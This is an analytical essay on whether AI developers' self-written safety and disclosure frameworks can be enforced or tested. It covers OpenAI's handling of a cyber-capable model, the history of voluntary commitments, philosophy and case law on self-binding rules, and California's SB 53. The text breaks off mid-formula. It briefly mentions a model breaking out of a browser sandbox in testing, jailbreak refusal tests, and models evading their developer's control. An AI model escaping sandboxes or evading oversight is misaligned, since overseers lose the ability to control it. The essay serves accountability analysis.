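# How self-set transparency standards for AI developers' evaluations can be enforced or tested

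## What are self-set transparency standards, and who controls them?

A self-set transparency standard is a disclosure rule that an institution writes for itself and can change. Companies that train advanced artificial intelligence (AI) models work under such rules for most of what they publish about testing those models. A company that reports how its model did in a safety test mostly picks the test, runs it and decides how much of the result to publish. By contrast, a listed company reports its profits under accounting rules that an outside board writes, and an outside auditor signs the accounts. Legislators in California, New York and the European Union have begun to attach legal duties to reporting on AI testing, but the companies still decide most of the details.

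An evaluation tests what a model can do, what it tends to do, or what its safeguards prevent. For example, testers might give the model a program with a known security flaw and record whether it writes working attack code. The score depends partly on elicitation, which means testers' efforts to bring out the model's full ability. Better tools, clearer instructions or more attempts can all raise the score. Frontier developers (companies that train the most capable general-purpose models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google) usually publish a system card when they release a model, reporting on that model's evaluations and safeguards.

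A safety framework covers all of a developer's releases. It sets out which dangers the developer tests for, which level of capability or risk (the threshold) triggers further safeguards, and what the developer will tell the public. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, counted twelve companies with such a document, under names such as "responsible scaling policy" and "frontier safety framework".

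### From a test result to a published sentence

OpenAI released its model GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, and its posts from the weeks before let readers follow one finding about hacking from the test to the public. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two thresholds, High and Critical, for each of the three kinds of dangerous capability the company tracks (biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement). A model is Critical in cybersecurity if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help, or if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on such a target given only a general goal.

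OpenAI first had to choose a test and the configuration of Astra to run it on. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a benchmark that measures whether a model can turn known flaws into working attacks. OpenAI worried about contamination, meaning that the answers might have been in the model's training data, so it built a replacement from 20 serious, more recently disclosed flaws it selected in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser. The results it shows come from a restricted access tier for security work, not the version ordinary users get. That is a sensible way to measure full ability, but a reader who missed the note disclosing the tier would misjudge the product on sale.

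OpenAI then judges internally whether the model has crossed the threshold. Its framework gives automated tests "indicative thresholds", scores set in advance as a sign that a model may have crossed the actual threshold, but does not include the scores themselves. Staff compile the results into a Capabilities Report for the Safety Advisory Group, a committee of OpenAI leaders, which makes a "holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence". The group can decide whether the model has crossed the threshold or ask experts to study it further. Experts did test Astra against a hardened browser and a hardened operating system, and it broke out of the browser's protective sandbox and ran commands on the host computer.

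OpenAI then chose how to word its conclusion. Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026) recounts that in August the company could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level. On 1 September, OpenAI wrote that it believed Astra met that level. The post reports a perfect score on a test whose validity OpenAI itself doubted, a much better result than the previous model's on a test that OpenAI built, and experts' findings on two products that OpenAI does not name. Details of unrepaired flaws help attackers, which is an obvious reason not to name the products, but an outsider cannot tell whether OpenAI left information out for security or for its own convenience.

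This finding was hardly self-serving, since it obliged OpenAI to strengthen its safeguards, and the company delayed parts of Astra's development and release while it did so. Claims that favour the developer deserve more suspicion. At the same launch, on 1 September, OpenAI reported that Astra refused 91.5% of requests on the company's own set of cyber jailbreak tests (attempts to talk a model out of its safeguards), compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Two days later, the corresponding item in OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) gave no figure, describing Astra only as "significantly more robust to jailbreaks" and referring readers to the full system card. The 91.5% claim is easier to test, because someone with the test set could repeat the measurement and get a different number, whereas it is much harder to say what result would prove "significantly" wrong.

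The system card also changed after release, and OpenAI (2026) logged the edits. In a note dated 22 September, it reported that it had updated some of the alignment evaluations and added Astra's results on the new versions to an appendix. The log lets readers see that the tests changed, which an unannounced edit would have hidden.

### What OpenAI promises to disclose

OpenAI's promise to publish such results is a single paragraph in section 5.2 of the Preparedness Framework. For "major deployments", the company promises to publish the scope of its testing, its capability evaluations for each tracked category, its reasons for deploying, and any other context that was decisive. If the model is beyond a High threshold, OpenAI also promises to publish information about its safeguards. The paragraph ends by allowing disclosures to be "redacted or summarized where necessary, such as to protect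 intellectual property or safety".

The list of contents is quite specific, and a system card with no account of the deployment decision would clearly fall short of it. But the allowance for redactions weakens the commitment. The words "such as" make intellectual property and safety only examples, so OpenAI could redact for other reasons, and it alone decides what is "necessary". The paragraph sets no deadline and does not require OpenAI to mark where something is missing. OpenAI could also replace a table of results with a summary without breaking any of the paragraph's terms.

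Its scope is also uncertain. OpenAI defines which deployments it must test, and these include significant AI agents that only its own staff use. It does not define the "major" deployments whose results it must publish. In an accompanying post, *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI instead promised findings with each frontier model release. A powerful internal agent would have to be tested, and it might count as a "major" deployment, but it probably would not count as a "release".

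### Four powers over one text

Rules often contain uncertain wording, and someone other than the author usually settles what it means. But OpenAI writes the standard, interprets it, judges whether it has complied, and amends it. A legal system would usually divide these four powers.

A developer that writes its own standard also decides how demanding it is. AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an outside critique, called the 2025 version clearly better than its predecessor. But it objected that the sections on safeguards generally don't specify how much assurance OpenAI requires, so the document "isn't much of a commitment". A developer can also write separate documents for different purposes. OpenAI designates its *Frontier Governance Framework* as its framework under SB 53, California's law on frontier AI, and keeps the Preparedness Framework for its "own approach"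 to the most serious risks.

Interpretation matters most when complying with a rule would be a burden. For a model at the Critical level in cybersecurity, the Preparedness Framework requires OpenAI to "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards that meet a Critical standard. OpenAI determined on 7 August 2026 that Astra might be Critical. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), many workloads were still on hold on 18 August, while some Astra training and evaluation continued under stricter security. By the time OpenAI announced on 1 September that Astra was Critical, it considered the safeguards sufficient for release. It is arguable whether the duty to halt began with the suspicion or the announcement, and whether a partial pause satisfies it. The Safety Advisory Group ultimately decides whether the framework covers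 an ambiguous case, and OpenAI's leadership makes all final decisions.

Compliance is likewise an internal matter. Any employee can report a suspected violation, and OpenAI promises to investigate and take "appropriate and proportional corrective action", but it does not promise to publish its findings. The chief executive or a delegate appoints the members of the Safety Advisory Group and can make decisions without them. A committee of OpenAI's own board can demand reports and reverse decisions, which is a real check but still an internal one. Outside evaluators take part if OpenAI decides that a model warrants it, and then only "when available and feasible".

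OpenAI calls the framework a "living document". As with other decisions, the advisory group recommends changes and the leadership decides whether to adopt them. Amendments can change even the limits on which models OpenAI may release, as the April 2025 rewrite did. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI had previously ruled out releasing any model above "medium" risk, but would now consider releasing "high risk" models with suitable protections, and even a "critical risk" model if a rival had already released a similar one. The change is smaller than it sounds in one respect, because the old ceiling applied to the risk left after safeguards. The new text also sets conditions for loosening protections in response to a rival. OpenAI must acknowledge the change publicly, judge that it does not meaningfully raise overall risk, and stay more protective than the rival. The rewrite also removed persuasion,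 previously one of the tracked risks, from the framework.

OpenAI published a change log with that rewrite. Stelling and colleagues point out that when a developer gives no log and no reasons, outsiders cannot easily tell a legitimate adaptation from a weakened promise. Some amendment is unavoidable because the models change faster than the documents. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports OpenAI's view that the framework, most of which dates from December 2023, no longer fits the systems it is building. In the 2025 text, OpenAI wrote that it expected to update the framework before any model reached Critical. On 18 August 2026 it said it would do so, and two weeks later it declared Astra Critical by a definition almost identical to the one from 2025. OpenAI was obliged to update the framework first only if "expected" was a promise rather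 than a forecast.

OpenAI is not unusual in this. Stelling and colleagues found that most of the twelve companies use phrases like "may consider" or "as appropriate" even for major steps such as pausing development, and often don't make clear who has the final say. The study covers what companies wrote, not what they did, so a developer with a vague framework may still behave well, but the vagueness makes it hard for outsiders to confirm that.

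### Voluntary commitments from 2023 to 2026

Governments have repeatedly asked developers for promises, but the promises have not changed who holds these four powers. At the White House in July 2023, seven companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, voluntarily committed to test their models before release and report publicly on capabilities and limitations. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies went further and agreed to publish safety frameworks with thresholds for severe risk. They also promised to be transparent about how they carried out the frameworks, except where disclosure would increase risk or reveal sensitive commercial information to a degree disproportionate to the public benefit. OpenAI allows itself to redact information on much the same two grounds.

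The Seoul commitments were due at the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. Before the summit, OpenAI (2025) reported on its own progress in meeting them. The current US administration has continued with voluntary arrangements. By August 2026 it had completed a framework for voluntary government reviews of advanced models, and according to Semafor it would not comment on whether it planned to release the text.

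On 29 September 2026 President Trump and six technology executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, "super intelligence" being the administration's new term for AI. Infosecurity Magazine lists the signatories as Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia. The accord runs to two pages, signatures included, and sets out four layers of control for each company:

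1. internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment (whether it behaves as intended) during training and deployment, and that keep it from hacking into other systems;
2. an internal team that checks whether those controls work and sees that the company fixes any problems;
3. an independent external auditor or evaluator that assesses the same controls;
4. an independent committee of the company's board that receives reports from all of them.

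Trump called the accord "morally binding". Scribner, Mills and Curi (2026) report in *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards* that he also told journalists the companies were "really going to be policing each other". The accord creates no new regulatory requirements and has no penalty for a company that skips a layer. Kumari notes in *US AI accord* that it establishes neither a common, government-appointed auditor nor a single method of testing. Each company can therefore choose and pay its own auditor.

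An outside audit goes further than the earlier White House commitments did on internal controls, and an auditor with good access could learn things that no system card contains. But the auditor reports to the board committee, and none of the four layers requires anyone to publish the findings, at least in the wording reproduced in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026). The signatories wrote that it "may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" as the technology develops.

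### Enforcement and testing

The accord provides for neither enforcement nor testing. Enforcement means that someone can impose a consequence, such as a fine, a court order or a cancelled contract, on a developer that breaks its standard. Testing here means that someone outside the developer can find out whether a published claim is true. People who call for "accountability" tend to want both, but either can exist without the other.

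SB 53 provides enforcement with little testing. California can fine a large developer up to $1 million for violating its own framework, though Stelling and colleagues add that what counts as a violation remains legally unclear. In the document it designates as its SB 53 framework, OpenAI says that it records a justification for accepting a model's remaining risks. If staff wrote that justification only after the company had decided to deploy, the state would have a penalty available, but a reader of the system card would see no sign of the problem.

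The reverse is true of Astra's hacking ability. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* describes tests that Irregular, a security company, ran in cooperation with OpenAI. Astra solved 86 of the 226 challenges in FrontierCyber, which use real systems, while GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34. These results support OpenAI's claim of a large increase in capability with evidence from tests that OpenAI did not run alone. However, Irregular worked with OpenAI's agreement, and the score alone does not settle whether Astra is Critical. If Astra had also solved 34, Irregular would have had grounds to dispute the claim but no authority to make OpenAI withdraw it.

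## When can an institution be held to a rule that it alone writes?

OpenAI's leadership can amend the Preparedness Framework whenever it chooses, which raises the question of whether the document binds OpenAI at all. Thomas Hobbes argued that such a rule cannot bind its author, because a person bound only to himself is not bound. In "Of Civil Laws", a chapter of *Leviathan* (1651), he applied this argument to a sovereign and the laws of the state. The sovereign makes and repeals those laws, so he can escape any law that troubles him by repealing it ("he that can bind, can release"). Hobbes inferred that the sovereign was already free before the repeal, since anyone who can be free at will is free.

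The philosopher Marcus Singer revived the argument in 1959 and applied it to moral duties. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Obligations to Oneself*, he started from three premises: if one person owes a duty to another, the second holds a right against the first; anyone who holds a right can give it up and so release the other person; and nobody can release himself from an obligation. Under the first two premises, someone who owed a duty to himself could release himself from it, which the third rules out. Singer concluded that there are no duties to oneself.

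An institution's power to repeal a rule does not mean it was free of the rule all along. If repeal requires a public announcement and affects only later conduct, the institution remains bound until it has followed that procedure. Hobbes could answer that a sovereign would abolish the procedure too, and he would be right about a true sovereign. But agencies and companies are subject to courts and legislatures, which can insist that they follow it.

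### A promise to somebody else

The usual reply to Hobbes is that a promise involves two people. If you owe a friend $5 for a coffee, you cannot cancel the debt, but your friend can. Hobbes's argument does not apply here because the person who is bound is different from the person who can release them.

This works only if there is another party, and a rule about someone is easily mistaken for a rule owed to them. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on promises, we owe promissory obligations only to those we have promised. In one of the encyclopedia's examples, you promise a friend to stop wearing tacky hats. The promise is about what you wear, but your friend is the one who can complain if you break it. Similarly, OpenAI's promise to publish test results is about what the public learns, but it does not follow that OpenAI owes publication to any member of the public.

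Perhaps OpenAI has made its promise to everybody. No single reader could then release OpenAI from it, which makes the promise look very strong. Daniel Kading, one of Singer's first critics, pointed out that we sometimes make promises to people who then die. Nobody is left to release us, yet the obligation remains. A promise to the public is similar in that nobody can waive it, but it is unclear which reader, if any, could demand that OpenAI keep it.

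A promisor can also word a promise so that they keep the power to release themselves from it. In "I will pay you $5 unless I change my mind", there is a creditor, but the debtor still decides whether to pay. A disclosure policy that the developer can amend without restriction has the same form.

Large institutions are a harder case because they have parts. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Obligations to Oneself*, Rousseau accepted the maxim that commitments to oneself do not bind, but argued that a citizen can still owe duties to the sovereign because each citizen is only a part of it. By the same reasoning, OpenAI's employees can have a duty to the company to follow the framework. The company could discipline someone who ignored it, but the company itself is no more bound than before.

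### American agencies and their own regulations

Government agencies write many of the rules they work under. In the 1950s the US Supreme Court had to decide whether an official could ignore a rule that he had the power to change. The case concerned Joseph Accardi, who had entered the United States without a visa in 1932. He admitted that the government could deport him, but in 1948 he applied to have the deportation suspended. Congress had left such decisions to the Attorney General's discretion. The Attorney General's regulations delegated this discretion to a Board of Immigration Appeals and required the Board to use its own judgment, although he appointed its members and could remove them at will.

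Accardi alleged that in October 1952 the Attorney General drew up a confidential list of a hundred "unsavory characters" to deport, including Accardi, and that the Justice Department circulated it to the Board. Six months later the Board ruled against him. In *United States ex rel. Accardi v. Shaughnessy* (1954), five U.S. Supreme Court justices held that the Attorney General could not sidestep the Board or dictate its decision "as long as the regulations remain operative". The Court gave Accardi a chance to prove his allegation and, if he succeeded, a new hearing before the Board, but it did not suspend the deportation.

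Justice Robert Jackson, writing for the four dissenters, took a position close to Hobbes's. The Attorney General had created the Board, named its members and could revise every decision it made, so its refusal was legally his. Jackson did not see how a court could overturn that refusal on the ground that the Attorney General had influenced his own staff too much. He also thought that Accardi had no right at stake, and compared the suspension of a deportation to a pardon. The majority agreed that Accardi had no right to a favourable decision, but held that the regulations gave him a right to the Board's own decision.

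Accardi then lost on the facts. At the new hearing, the trial court found that the Board members had decided freely, and the U.S. Supreme Court upheld that finding in *Shaughnessy v. United States ex rel. Accardi* (1955). According to the evidence, there had been no list as such, and only one of the five Board members definitely knew before the decision that the Attorney General's deportation programme covered Accardi. Justice Hugo Black objected that the finding rested almost entirely on the members' own denials. The regulations still bound the Attorney General, but the best evidence of any breach was the memories of people who worked for him.

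*Service v. Dulles* (1957) applied the same principle to a Secretary of State whom Congress had allowed to dismiss staff "in his absolute discretion". The State Department's loyalty board had repeatedly cleared the diplomat John Service, and a Deputy Under Secretary had approved its findings. In December 1951 a separate Civil Service Commission board found reasonable doubt about his loyalty, and Secretary Dean Acheson dismissed him the day he received its opinion. The U.S. Supreme Court held the dismissal invalid. The law had not required the Secretary to limit his discretion by regulation, but once he had done so, he could not disregard the regulations while they remained unchanged.

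The department had revised those regulations a few months before the dismissal, and the two sides disagreed about which version applied. Service said that nobody had told him about the new one until he was already in court. The justices did not have to choose, because Acheson had broken both. Under the 1949 version, the Deputy's decision in Service's favour closed the case. The 1951 version required a decision based on the complete file, and Acheson stated in an affidavit that he had not read the testimony or formed his own view of the evidence. This gave Service the proof that Accardi had lacked. The 1949 version offered staff these protections only "so far as possible", but that did not help the government, because the department had handled the case under the regulations until the dismissal.

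William Vitarelli was an education specialist for the Department of the Interior in Palau. The Secretary could have dismissed him without giving a reason, but cited national security, and the department had an order setting out how to conduct security dismissals. In *Vitarelli v. Seaton* (1959), all nine justices of the U.S. Supreme Court agreed that the Secretary then had to follow the order. Justice Felix Frankfurter wrote that an agency that adopts a procedure is bound by it.

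One of the breaches in that case involved a clause much like the exceptions in today's safety frameworks. The order required the charges to be as specific and detailed as security considerations allowed. At the hearing, officials questioned Vitarelli at length about people, organisations and activities that the charges did not mention. The Court reasoned that if officials could ask about these matters openly, security could not have been the reason for omitting them. OpenAI likewise allows itself to redact its reports "where necessary". *Vitarelli* suggests that such an exception can have limits, provided that someone independent can compare the stated reason for using it with a record of what happened.

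The department also tried to repair its mistake in 1956, while the lawsuit was under way, by issuing a replacement notice that bore the original 1954 date and left out the security reason. None of the justices accepted that this made the 1954 dismissal valid. Four would have treated the notice as a new dismissal from October 1956, and even the majority, which ordered the department to take Vitarelli back, said that the Secretary could still dismiss him lawfully later. These cases therefore protect people under a rule while it is in force, but don't give them a right to have the rule kept.

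### Published guidelines in EU law

The leading European case concerned a cartel among makers of insulated pipes for district heating. The European Commission, which enforces EU competition law, fined the companies using guidelines it had published in 1998, after the infringements. Under the new method, the starting amount of a fine depended on how serious the infringement was, not on the company's sales of the product concerned. Several companies complained that the Commission was applying the guidelines retroactively. A lower court replied that the guidelines were not part of the legal framework, which consisted only of the regulation allowing fines of up to 10% of turnover, and that this regulation had not changed.

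The European Court of Justice rejected that reasoning on appeal in *Dansk Rørindustri and Others v Commission of the European Communities* (2005). In an earlier case about internal measures, the Court had held that an administration may depart from its own rule of practice in an individual case only if it gives reasons compatible with equal treatment. It thought this applied even more strongly to rules meant for outsiders. An institution that publishes such rules and announces that it will apply them limits its own discretion. If it then departs from them, a court may find that it has breached the principle of equal treatment or that of legitimate expectations, which protects people who reasonably relied on what the institution led them to expect.

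The Commission still won, because it may raise the general level of fines at any time within the legal maximum, and the Court held that companies in a cartel could reasonably have foreseen such a change.

The Court was also strict about which statements create expectations. Some companies that had cooperated with the investigation wanted the fine reductions that the Commission had given in the past and had set out in a draft notice on leniency. The Court held that past practice created no entitlement, and that nobody could rely on a text that was plainly a draft. Companies could rely on the final notice, because the Commission had written in it that they could, but they could expect only a percentage reduction, not a particular method of calculating the fine. If a similar principle applied to AI developers, a long habit of publishing detailed system cards would not oblige a company to publish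 the next one.

The EU rule is looser than the American one in that an EU institution can depart from its guidelines in a particular case if its reasons satisfy a court. An American agency has to follow its regulation until the agency amends it.

### What can bind a private company

Neither doctrine applies directly to a company like OpenAI. The regulations in *Accardi* had the force of law because Congress had given the Attorney General the power to make them. Equal treatment and legitimate expectations, as the Court used them in *Dansk Rørindustri*, limit how EU institutions exercise public power. A company that posts a safety framework on its website exercises no such power, and it can usually treat two customers differently without explaining why. Frankfurter made the same distinction in *Vitarelli* when he compared the Secretary's freedom to dismiss without reasons to that of a private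 employer with no collective bargaining contract. A private company's duty to follow its own rules must come from another source, most obviously a contract.

A contract needs reasonably definite terms. English and American law also require consideration, meaning that each side gives or promises something in exchange. A framework on a website normally fails this test because its readers have given nothing for it. But if a hospital buys access to a model, and the developer promises in the contract to follow its framework, the hospital can sue over a breach or choose to overlook it. Contract law has its own version of Hobbes's argument, which is that a promise is "illusory", and does not count as consideration, if the promisor keeps complete freedom not to perform. The hospital should therefore insist that the contract specify a dated version of the framework or limit later changes to it.

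Employers' policies have raised the same problem. In 1986 the telephone company Pacific Bell told its managers that it would offer them retraining and other posts if their jobs disappeared. The policy was to last as long as no change materially affected the company's business plan. Pacific Bell withdrew it in 1992. In *Asmus v. Pacific Bell* (2000), the California Supreme Court treated the policy as a contract, but allowed the company to end it after a reasonable time, with reasonable notice and without affecting vested benefits. The result resembles those in the agency cases, though the court relied on contract law.

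Promissory estoppel can make a promise enforceable even if nothing was given in exchange. Most American courts follow the version in the Restatement (Second) of Contracts, an influential summary of the law by the American Law Institute. Under that version, the promisor must have had reason to expect that someone would act on the promise, someone must have acted on it, and enforcing it must be the only way to avoid injustice. A court can limit the remedy, for example to what the person lost by relying on the promise. English courts generally allow promissory estoppel only as a defence.

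Suppose a university picks a model for a five-year study because the developer has promised to publish error rates with every update, and the developer later stops doing so. To hold the developer to the promise, the university would have to show that it knew about the promise, that it chose the model because of it, and that relying on it was reasonable. The last point is hard to show if the policy lets the developer amend it at any time. A member of the public who read the policy but did not act on it has no claim of this kind.

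Comply-or-explain codes are less demanding, because a company may depart from the code if it discloses the departure and gives reasons. In Britain, the Financial Reporting Council writes the UK Corporate Governance Code. Following the code is voluntary, but the stock market's listing rules require companies to report whether they have done so. This works only if there is a benchmark, companies regularly report against it, and readers can act on a poor excuse. Here the readers are shareholders, who can vote against directors. Unlike in the EU cases, courts do not normally weigh the company's reasons.

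Someone other than the company usually writes such a code, but American securities rules use a similar method for codes that companies write themselves. A public company must disclose whether it has a code of ethics for its chief executive and senior financial officers, and if it has none, explain why. It must also disclose substantive amendments and waivers within four business days. If the company learns of a material departure from the code and doesn't act within a reasonable time, that also counts as a waiver. A comparable rule for safety frameworks would let developers change them but make it harder to do so quietly or to ignore them.

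Claims under consumer protection law and claims by investors usually depend on whether a statement misled people, rather than on whether the company had promised them anything.

### Six conditions

These arguments and cases suggest six conditions for a self-set rule to bind its author. If any of them is missing, the author can usually avoid the rule easily. Meeting all six does not create a legal duty unless a statute, a contract or some other legal doctrine supports it.

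1. The text is public and dated. Hobbes himself held that a command is law only for those who have the means to know about it. Dates matter because, as in Service's case, the two sides may otherwise argue about which version applied.
2. It is specific enough to breach. There has to be some conduct that would plainly violate it, such as missing a deadline or omitting a named test.
3. The institution owes it to someone. That person or body, which could be a customer or a regulator, can demand performance, and the institution cannot waive the duty on their behalf.
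4. Changes are visible and not retroactive. The institution can still free itself, but only for the future and in public. Otherwise it could do what the Department of the Interior tried to do to Vitarelli and rewrite the record after a dispute has begun.
5. Someone else can decide what it means. Hobbes warned that a crafty interpreter can give a law a new sense and so become the legislator. An author with the final word on interpretation hardly needs to amend the text.
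6. A breach leaves evidence outside the institution. Courts can sometimes force evidence out, but Accardi got his hearing and still had to rely mostly on insiders' accounts of their own conduct.

Two invented clauses illustrate how much depends on drafting. A developer might write:

> We will share relevant findings from our safety evaluations for major releases, as appropriate. We may update this policy as our understanding develops.

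Or it might write:

> Version 3 takes effect on 1 March 2027. Within 14 days of offering a model to customers, we will publish its score on every test in Annex A and the number of attempts per task. We will mark any figure we withhold and give the reason. We owe this duty to every customer whose contract refers to this version. We and the customer will jointly choose an arbitrator to settle disputes. A change will apply only to models released at least 60 days after we announce the change. Before each release, we will deposit our complete test logs with an independent custodian, who will give the arbitrator access on request.

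| Condition | Vague clause | Precise clause |
|---|---|---|
| Public and dated | Public, but with no date or version | Version number and starting date |
| Specific enough to breach | "Relevant", "major" and "as appropriate" excuse almost any omission | A late report or an unmarked gap is a breach |
| Owed to someone | Names nobody | Customers whose contracts refer to it |
| Changes visible and not retroactive | The developer could overwrite the page without notice | 60 days' notice, and only for later models |
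| Someone else decides the meaning | The developer decides | A jointly chosen arbitrator decides |
| Evidence outside the institution | Only what the developer publishes | Anyone can spot a missing score, and a custodian has the logs |

Suppose Annex A lists twelve tests, and the developer runs them all but publishes only seven scores, without comment. Under the vague clause, the developer can reply that the other five were not relevant, and a critic can't point to anything in the text that contradicts this. Any reader can see that five scores are missing under the precise clause, and a customer can take the omission to the arbitrator.

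A breach is harder to catch if the developer publishes all twelve scores but runs the test of harmful requests five times and reports only the run in which the model refused most often. Readers would see a complete table. Complete logs would show the other four runs, but the developer compiles the logs. The custodian can show that nobody altered them after the deposit, but not that the developer handed over all five runs. Even the precise clause therefore meets the sixth condition only in part.

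A precise rule burdens honest developers too. If Annex A had included ExploitBench, the hacking benchmark that OpenAI replaced when it tested Astra, OpenAI would have had to keep publishing a score it considered unreliable until the notice period ended. It could have added a warning and the new results, so the burden is tolerable, but a long list of ageing tests would become a nuisance.

A dishonest developer could use the same power to amend Annex A to drop an embarrassing test before the next release. Customers would have 60 days' warning and could object or buy elsewhere, but the clause would not let them stop the change. The developer could also avoid the trouble by choosing the vague clause at the start, and no doctrine described here would require a private company to choose the precise one.

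## What does California's SB 53 make binding?

A legislature can require developers to follow their own standards, a duty that contract law and promissory estoppel usually fail to create. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), in force since 1 January 2026, requires the largest AI developers to write a safety framework, publish it and comply with it. Each developer still decides how much its framework demands, because the law sets no safety standard of its own. CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) describes the law as a compromise. In 2024, Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a stricter bill, SB 1047, which would have required outside safety audits and a "kill switch" for emergencies.

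### The duties and who owes them

SB 53 applies to frontier developers, meaning those that have trained or begun to train a general-purpose model using more than 10^26 computing operations, counting those used in any later fine-tuning. A frontier developer is "large" if it and its affiliates together had gross revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. Outsiders can often find a company's revenue, but they usually depend on the developer for the computing figure. Under the law, California's Department of Technology is to review these definitions every year and consider whether outsiders can verify which companies they cover.

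Most of the duties concern "catastrophic risk", meaning a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model doing one of three things: giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carrying out, without meaningful human oversight, a cyberattack or an act that would be a crime such as murder or theft if a human did it; or evading the control of its developer or user. A developer can leave out its tests for bias or everyday factual errors without breaching SB 53.

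Only large developers have to publish a framework. It must describe how the developer "approaches" ten subjects, including thresholds, safeguards, outside assessment, the security of unreleased models and risks from using its models internally. The law doesn't specify what the approach should be. A developer could write that it will consult outside experts "when we consider it useful", which would arguably describe an approach to outside assessment but would be very hard to violate.

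Large developers must review the framework at least once a year. If they change it materially, they have 30 days to publish the new text and a justification. They don't need approval or have to give advance notice. A developer could therefore weaken a safeguard, release a model the next day and publish the amended framework four weeks later.

A frontier developer of any size must publish a transparency report by the time it releases a new or substantially modified frontier model. The basic report includes the release date, the languages and types of output the model supports, its intended uses and any general restrictions. Large developers must add summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, the extent to which outside evaluators took part, and other steps they took under the framework. A system card that contains this information meets the requirement.

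The transparency report is due only when a developer makes a model available to third parties. For models in internal use, large developers send summaries of their risk assessments to California's Office of Emergency Services every three months or on another reasonable schedule they choose. These summaries and the incident reports that developers must file with the same office are exempt from the state's public records law.

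SB 53 also forbids every frontier developer from making a "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk from its models or how it manages that risk. Large developers must not mislead people about their compliance with their frameworks either. The law exempts statements that were both made in good faith and reasonable under the circumstances, so an honest but careless claim can still be a violation. Because the exemption covers only statements, a large developer that sincerely misreads its framework may have a defence for claiming to have complied, but the exemption doesn't excuse its failure to comply.

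Developers may redact what they publish where necessary to protect trade secrets, their own cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. They must describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as the reason allows, and keep the unredacted information for five years. These requirements are stricter than the redaction clause in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, and they preserve evidence that a court could compare with the stated reason, as the justices did in *Vitarelli*. But the law requires only summaries of assessments and results, so a developer could avoid the redaction requirements by writing a summary short enough that it contains nothing to redact.

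### What the developer still chooses

| Subject | What SB 53 fixes | What the developer chooses |
|---|---|---|
| Dangers | The definition of catastrophic risk | Which tests to run, and how hard to try to bring out the model's abilities |
| Thresholds | The framework must describe how the developer defines and assesses them | Where they lie and what evidence is enough |
| Safeguards | The framework must describe how the developer applies them | Which ones to use and how strong they must be |
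| Results | A summary by the release date | How much detail to give |
| Outside evaluators | The report must state the extent of their involvement | Whether to involve any, and on what terms |
| Amendments | Publication and a justification within 30 days | The change and the reason for it |

SB 53 gives cautious lawyers a reason to prefer vague wording, because a more specific framework gives the state more ways to prove a violation. Gallagher reports in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* that Anthropic published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework just before the law took effect. That document sets risk tiers but attaches no binding safeguards to them. The more detailed commitments stayed in Anthropic's voluntary Responsible Scaling Policy. OpenAI has likewise designated a separate document as its SB 53 framework.

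A company can have a legitimate reason to keep two documents, such as wanting to try out an ambitious commitment without risking a fine. If it had to put everything in one document, it might drop the commitment altogether. But readers may mistake the detailed document for the enforceable one. Gallagher also cites Dean Ball's argument that the law is right not to prescribe standards, because the technology changes too quickly for policymakers to write good ones. That is a reason to let technical experts write the standards, but those experts don't have to work for the companies that must follow them.

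Legislators considered a more demanding version of the bill. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), a July 2025 hearing analysis, set out amendments that would have required annual third-party audits of whether developers complied with their own safety protocols. The audits would have started in 2030, to give the small auditing industry time to grow. The bill would also have required developers to disclose how far outsiders could reproduce their risk assessments, how much access outside testers had before release, and what limits the developer placed on what those testers could publish.

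The law that Newsom signed that September contains none of these requirements. The July bill would also have made developers publish their assessments of internal use, which they now send to the state in confidence. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) noted in a later analysis that the bill had changed to address opponents' concerns. But not every change weakened the bill. According to the committee's July summary, it required developers to "write, implement" and publish a protocol, and the final law adds the words "comply with".

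California has since begun to regulate AI auditors, but a developer can still release a model without hiring one. According to Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors*, two laws Newsom signed in September 2026 create a compulsory register of AI auditors and a voluntary state credential for "independent verification organizations". Auditors must avoid conflicts of interest and keep their reports for ten years.

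### Would the penalties deter a large developer?

California's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15* allows a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity. The penalty applies to missing or inadequate documents, false statements, unreported incidents and failures to comply with the framework. Only the Attorney General can sue for it. The section applies only to large developers, so a smaller frontier developer that publishes no transparency report breaks the law but faces no penalty under this section.

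The $1 million cap is 0.2% of $500 million, the annual revenue at which a developer counts as large.

Suppose a developer could release a model a week earlier by skipping a test that its framework requires. If it cares only about money, it gains from the violation when

G > p × n × F

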